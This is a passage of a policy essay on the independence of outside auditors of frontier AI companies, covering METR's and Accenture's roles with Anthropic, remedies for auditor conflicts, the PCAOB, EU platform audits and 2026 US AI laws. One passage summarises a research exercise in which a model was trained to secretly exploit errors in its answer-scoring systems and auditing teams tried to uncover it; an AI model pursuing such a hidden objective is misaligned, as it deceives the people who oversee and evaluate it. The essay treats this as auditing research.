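The last point is the hardest to answer because METR can't order Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a model. METR itself once made more modest claims. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit.

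METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a bad report, but people would notice because it has publicly promoted METR's access. They would be much less likely to notice if Anthropic answered questions more slowly or refused a few requests. METR could make refusals visible by publishing how many requests it made and how many Anthropic turned down.

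METR's later work also counts against the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check. Seven weeks after the article appeared, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's warning threshold, and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had redacted. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left both out. But this is one case, and the finding of rapid progress fitted Anthropic's public warnings. It doesn't show how METR would handle a finding that could seriously damage the company.

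The free tokens are a smaller problem when METR uses them to test a model, since it has to run the model to test it. But according to Bot Mutiny, most of the tokens METR used for its November assessment went to analysing data. That is closer to a subsidy, because METR could have paid for the analysis or used another company's model. The sums can be large, since the free credits stolen from METR were worth about $600,000. METR could report the value of the tokens it receives and pay for those it doesn't need for testing.

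The chain of grants is weaker evidence of bias than the personal ties, because it runs through several organisations and nobody has shown that a funder tried to influence a report. METR's general disclosure of personal ties is honest but not very useful to someone reading a particular report. It would be better to state in each report whether anyone who worked on it has a close friend, partner or former colleague at the company. METR already disclosed the declined job offer in this way. The review Gyges proposes would also be worth the effort, given the doubts it could settle.

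An auditor's size matters less when the question is narrow. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff could study how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, but they couldn't have checked whether thousands of employees were following every safety rule. Gyges also argues that societies mostly limit industry self-regulation to entertainment, as with film ratings. The nuclear industry's INPO is a counterexample, but it had the backing of a government regulator, which most AI evaluators lack.

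### Whether the evaluators meet Anthropic's conditions

METR's embedded team uses equipment and offices that Anthropic supplies, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Anthropic's condition that evaluators not depend on it operationally. Any embedded evaluator will need some support of this kind, since the evidence is on the company's systems. A more practical test is whether the evaluator could still pay its staff and publish its report if the company suddenly withdrew its support and access. METR probably could, as it takes no money from Anthropic, but it would have to abandon any work that still needed access.

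Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. If the two companies fell out over an unfavorable report, Accenture could lose its evaluation work and damage a much larger business relationship. Accenture also plans to invest at least $1 billion of its own, but much of that money could be wasted if Anthropic stopped working with it, so the investment doesn't make it more independent.

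Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic argues that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing that accountability. This is reasonable as long as Anthropic and its customers don't treat Accenture's involvement as proof that the models are safe.

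### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Protects against losing fees | Protects against losing access | Weakens personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Only if the company can't choose the auditor | No | No |
| Assignment by a third party | Yes, if the company doesn't set the fee | Yes, if the company must admit the auditor | Yes, if the third party checks for them |
| Payment by an insurer | Yes, if the insurer chooses the auditor | Only if the insurer insists on access | No |
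| Rotation | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cooling-off periods | No | No | Yes, for future jobs |
| Several auditors at once | No | No | No, but one may expose another's bias |

Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because no pooled or government funding exists yet. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the deepest audits would cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic could start a pool alone by giving part of the money to an independent body and letting that body choose the evaluator. But if the AI companies controlled the pool together, they might all prefer a lenient evaluator.

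A smaller reform is to pay the auditor's full fee before the work begins. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for their ratings. An auditor paid in advance can't lose that fee, but it may still worry about being hired again the next year.

Having a third party assign the auditor protects independence the most, because the company can no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. In the earlier calculation, a harsh opinion would then cost the auditor nothing, so even a small chance of exposure would make honesty the better choice unless the company paid a bribe. Drawing at random from every firm in the market would be risky for AI, since few evaluators understand both frontier models and, for example, biological weapons. The third party could instead draw from a short list of qualified teams and exclude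 those with close ties to the company. The third party would itself need protection from the AI companies' influence.

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a good reason to want the truth. Credit ratings offer some indirect evidence that it matters who pays for an assessment. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no direct financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one. It might also keep the audit results to itself, because publishing them would help rival insurers set their prices.

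Rotation makes each client less valuable to the auditor. With a three-year limit, an auditor that signs a harsh report in its first year loses at most two more years of work. In the earlier example, those years are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = $1.71 million, compared with $9 million without a limit. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, probably because they still needed to attract other plants. In AI, each rotation might also require a new team to spend months learning how a company trains and monitors its models.

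Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and the companies it checks, reduce the temptation to impress a future employer, but they don't address friendships between auditors and company staff or the fees the company pays. A long wait could also discourage good researchers from becoming auditors, particularly if an AI company would pay them several times as much. It might be enough to apply the longest wait to the people who sign the audit opinion.

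Hiring several auditors at once makes a false opinion more likely to be discovered. In the single-client example, if a second auditor raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the expected loss from a soft opinion would rise from $900,000 to $4.5 million. But the company could choose two lenient auditors, and each could do less work in the hope that the other would catch any mistakes. Two full audits would also expose the company's secrets to more people.

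Gujarat's repeat checks were a cheaper version of the same idea. If an AI auditor ran 50 tests, a second team could redo ten of them, chosen at random after the auditor had submitted its results. If the auditor had falsified three results, the second team would have about a 50% chance of redoing at least one of those tests. The second team should come from a body that neither the company nor the first auditor chose and that doesn't compete for the company's work, such as a university or government institute.

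## Licensing, inspecting and requiring auditors by law

A second team can recheck an auditor's work only if somebody has the right to open the auditor's files. In the United States, inspectors have that right over the accountants who audit listed companies. These accountants must also pass exams before they can sign an opinion, investors can sue them over a false one, and the law protects staff who report wrongdoing. A shareholder who knows nothing about an accounting firm can therefore rely partly on these checks. AI auditors face much less oversight of this kind, although several laws passed in 2026 have begun to change that.

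### Exams, lawsuits and protected staff

American accountants need a state licence to sign audits, which requires passing a four-part exam and gaining supervised experience. A written exam would show little about whether someone can find a hidden goal in a language model, but a practical exam might show more. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such an exercise. The researchers trained a model to secretly exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, failed.

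A licensing body could test candidates with similar exercises, much as accredited laboratories must analyse samples whose contents only the test organiser knows. The results would be informative only if the planted flaws resembled real ones. The fourth team's failure also suggests that a licence is of little use if the company denies the auditor the access it needs.

Liability is harder to arrange, because most people who rely on an audit have no contract with the auditor. A company called Ultramares lent money to a rubber importer after seeing accounts certified by the audit firm Touche, but the importer was insolvent. In 1931 New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not sue Touche for carelessness, since auditors might otherwise owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of strangers. It could sue for fraud, which included signing an opinion without genuinely believing it. Two years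 later, Congress gave investors in newly issued shares the right to sue the auditor without proving fraud. The auditor has to show that it investigated reasonably.

Anyone harmed by an AI model after an auditor vouched for it might face the same obstacle as Ultramares. But unlimited liability would not work well either. A catastrophe could cost far more than an evaluator with 35 employees owns, so lawsuits could not compensate the victims, and the threat of them would deter careful people from entering the field. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practice, so careless auditors would remain liable.

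Staff may be the only people who know that an auditor's opinion is false. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, protects AI developers' employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has added stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. Auditors' employees need protection too, as Andersen's treatment of its technical expert on Enron suggests. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that the whistleblower law passed after Enron also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. An AI evaluator's staff may have to rely on more general employment laws, especially if the developer isn't listed.

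### How the PCAOB reopens audit files

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random. They usually read only parts of each file, such as the evidence for the company's revenue, and question the auditors who did the work. If the inspectors think the evidence is too weak, the firm can respond before the PCAOB publishes its report.

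The published report describes each serious deficiency but replaces the audited company's name with a label such as "Issuer A". The working papers stay confidential, though the PCAOB can share them with the SEC and some other authorities. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls also stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

In 2023, PCAOB inspectors concluded that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the opinion the auditor had signed, up from 40% in 2022. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and to 20% at the four largest US firms. These figures don't show how common bad audits are, because inspectors look for risky audits to review. Nor does a deficiency mean that the company's accounts were wrong, since an auditor that never checked the cash balance with the bank may still have been right about it. But financial auditing has exams, lawsuits and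 a century of practice behind it, so it would be surprising if AI auditors did better in their first few years.

Inspection is less effective if the firm knows which files the inspectors will open. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Its staff then reworked the papers for audits they had already signed. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

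Inspectors also need a penalty for anyone who refuses them access. For years, China kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms there. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges if China continued to refuse. The PCAOB gained access two years later, and its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed.

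Critics say the PCAOB punishes few of the audit failures it finds. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits that inspectors had found at the four largest US firms since the PCAOB began work. The PCAOB had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff, with $6.5 million in fines. The PCAOB could reply that inspections are meant to improve firms' work, and that firms may be more open with an inspector who doesn't fine them for every error. That argument is less convincing for the worst firms. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, which had copied old working papers and faked reviews for audits used in more than 1,500 filings. PCAOB inspectors had already found serious problems at the firm, but it had kept signing audit opinions.

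### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They expect it to keep up with the private sector because it would sit outside government. They also want people in the field to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities, so that an auditor could qualify to examine information security without expertise in biological weapons. In the meantime, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public analysis of how good existing audits are.

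Unlike the PCAOB, an AI inspector could inspect every audit file every year, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. There would then be no secret list of audits selected for inspection for an auditor to steal. But the inspector would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the AI companies, and one more organisation would hold all the companies' secrets.

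An inspector would be better at judging some audits than others. An inspector can easily tell whether an auditor obtained complete logs or tested the right model. But if an auditor concluded from ambiguous evidence that catastrophic risk was low, the inspector might disagree without being able to show that the auditor had been careless.

Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing. The United States still has no national body that re-examines AI auditors' files, but states have made more progress on accreditation. CIO Dive describes two bills that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets out how "independent verification organisations" can assess AI systems. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, these organisations will need appropriate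 expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The scheme is voluntary and starts on 1 January 2027.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 813 distinguished two kinds of audit. One checked whether an AI system complied with state law, and the other assessed it against an "advanced safety standard". People relying on an audit could learn much more from the second kind, but only once someone has written an adequate standard. The law therefore also provides for working groups to identify safety standards.

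Virginia has moved more cautiously. In April its governor signed a law that orders a study of verification organisations but does not create any, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for such organisations. Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, in which expert-led organisations would assess AI products against standards the state sets.

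### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU already requires audits close to what many people want for AI. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor judges whether the company meets each obligation, including a duty to assess and reduce risks such as harm to children. The auditor must give reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two standard levels.

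The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its response to any recommendations. It may first remove confidential information and anything that would weaken its security, endanger the public or harm users. But it must send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for the removals. A company that removed an embarrassing finding would therefore have to justify the removal to regulators that can fine it. Facebook's regulator also had the full version of PwC's 2013 assessment, so this protection depends on the regulator acting on what it reads.

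For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Negative overall opinions were common in the first round of audit reports, which companies published from late November 2024. This is unsurprising, because if an auditor tests 50 obligations and a company has an independent 97% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is only 22% (0.97⁵⁰). Financial auditors would often give such a company a qualified opinion instead. The conclusions on the obligations that matter to a reader are therefore more useful than the overall opinion.

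Critics have found weaknesses in the separate conclusions too. The company must give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and these can matter a great deal where the law is vague. For example, platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner. If a platform meets its own benchmark of three days, an auditor who accepts that benchmark will pass it, even if a child's parents would consider three days far too long. Some auditors in the first round also declined to reach conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which were among the most important to readers.

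Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the act passed, that auditors who depend on a few very large clients could end up serving those clients' interests. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push companies to turn difficult judgements about speech into routines that are easy to count. An AI company could respond in the same way, by running more safety tests that produce a simple score and fewer open-ended investigations.

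The Commission also runs its own investigations. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from one it had opened almost a year before the first audits appeared.

### What AI laws require in December 2026

No law in force in the United States yet requires an outside audit of a frontier AI developer. Illinois will be the first state to require one.

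| Rules | Status | Role of outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but needn't hire any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No required audit |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly audits required from 1 January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary assessments by approved organisations |
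| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published safety document if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements resemble the first two of METR's four tests for redactions, which cover what the company removed and why. However, nobody independent has to confirm that the reasons are true, and the developer doesn't automatically send the full document to a regulator, as a European platform must.

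The law firm Cooley (2026) confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires independent audits of developers' compliance. A developer that made little use of outside evaluators can still satisfy SB 53 by disclosing this. The law does give relying parties some reason to believe what a developer publishes, because making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is illegal and carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

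Illinois goes further, with a law the governor signed in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and their own use of unreleased models, and update it every year. An outside auditor must then check their compliance, under rules on access, records and the publication of results. The auditor must be independent and experienced, get all the material it needs, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). Requiring auditors to follow those rules is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but a developer could write confidentiality rules that make an honest opinion hard to publish. Much will depend on how the state interprets the law's publication rules when they conflict with a developer's confidentiality rules.

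An Illinois auditor will mostly be checking compliance, so a company could cover every required topic with weak commitments and still pass.

The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the first fine could never exceed 0.2% of revenue. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide revenue, or $30 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that refused to hire an auditor might save at least as much as it paid in its first Illinois fine. Bad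 publicity may deter a developer more than the Illinois fine, especially if its customers have started asking for audits.

Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' AI safety laws as nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as a de facto national standard. A developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme just for Illinois, so a single state's audit rule could affect most frontier models. The Trump administration opposes state AI laws, and the audit rule could disappear if Congress overrides them.

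Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and for a company that searched properly but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while experts are scarce, but it also gives companies less reason to want the shortage to end. Signing is only one way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act, and Meta declined to sign when the code appeared.

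### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president signed a voluntary accord. Its main steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, are for each company to set up internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and have a board committee consider the auditors' reports. None of these steps requires a public audit opinion.

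The White House published deadlines on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

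The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably use. An auditor who wants clear criteria should ask for a say in those standards before signing the contract.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Its wording leaves open turning the steps into law later, but critics want a law now. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

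The companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on their eight 2023 pledges, using only what the companies had disclosed. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. A company that kept a promise without telling anyone would have scored badly, so the study measures openness as well as behaviour. But relying parties face the same limit, since they can't give credit for something they never hear about.

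Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals for legislation. Its June framework would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, within six months of the rules taking effect. Evaluators would be rated and assigned to stop companies picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would also penalise false statements and protect whistleblowers.

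In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

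A licence can be taken away from an auditor who signs worthless opinions, as BF Borgers did. There is still a decent argument against requiring one. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, a licensing office might take years to learn how to recognise them, and the firms best at filling in applications may not be the best at finding dangerous behaviour. The June framework's ratings and assignments could serve much the same purpose as licences, since a badly rated evaluator would get few assignments. If a law included neither system, a company would be free to hire the least demanding auditor.

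The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress, one from each party, would have the federal government license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hire, according to DLA Piper. Developers could still look for the most lenient licensed firm, so licensing works best when a third party assigns firms to developers.

In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would require companies to have evaluators working inside them, which would make METR much less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks,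 an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow down. This is a good reason for Congress not to copy Anthropic's draft, but it is a weak argument against required audits, because they would also expose Anthropic's own mistakes. The details that would most help a leading company deserve close attention, such as who may qualify as an evaluator and which state laws the federal law would override.

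### Government testers with secret criteria

A government could also audit models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has updated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Government testers don't need the company's fees, and they may know things about foreign hackers or weapons that no private auditor could learn. The government can also restrict access to a model, which a private auditor such as METR cannot do. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took the models off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

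But governments have interests of their own. CAISI's previous director, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. The US government also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which could make it slow to report that one of them has a dangerous model. A private auditor doesn't answer to the president. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt governments alone would have enough expertise and staff or move fast enough.

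OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for listing duties without explaining that they form a sequence or stating the steps that come first. Most plans for AI audits have the same problem. Before a legally required audit can take place, somebody has to write the criteria and train the people who will apply them.

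Governments may keep their testing criteria secret. An executive order in June gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing frontier models before release, with up to 30 days for the government to examine each model. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would share the details of the voluntary framework only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

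A government approval under a secret framework would not meet the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, which requires that the people relying on an assessment can see its criteria. The public would learn that a model had passed, but not whether the test covered cyberattacks, biological weapons or something much less worrying, or how dangerous a model would have to be to fail.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. Those reasons don't apply to the categories of risk, the threshold for each, or the name of the agency that ran the tests, so the government could publish all three.
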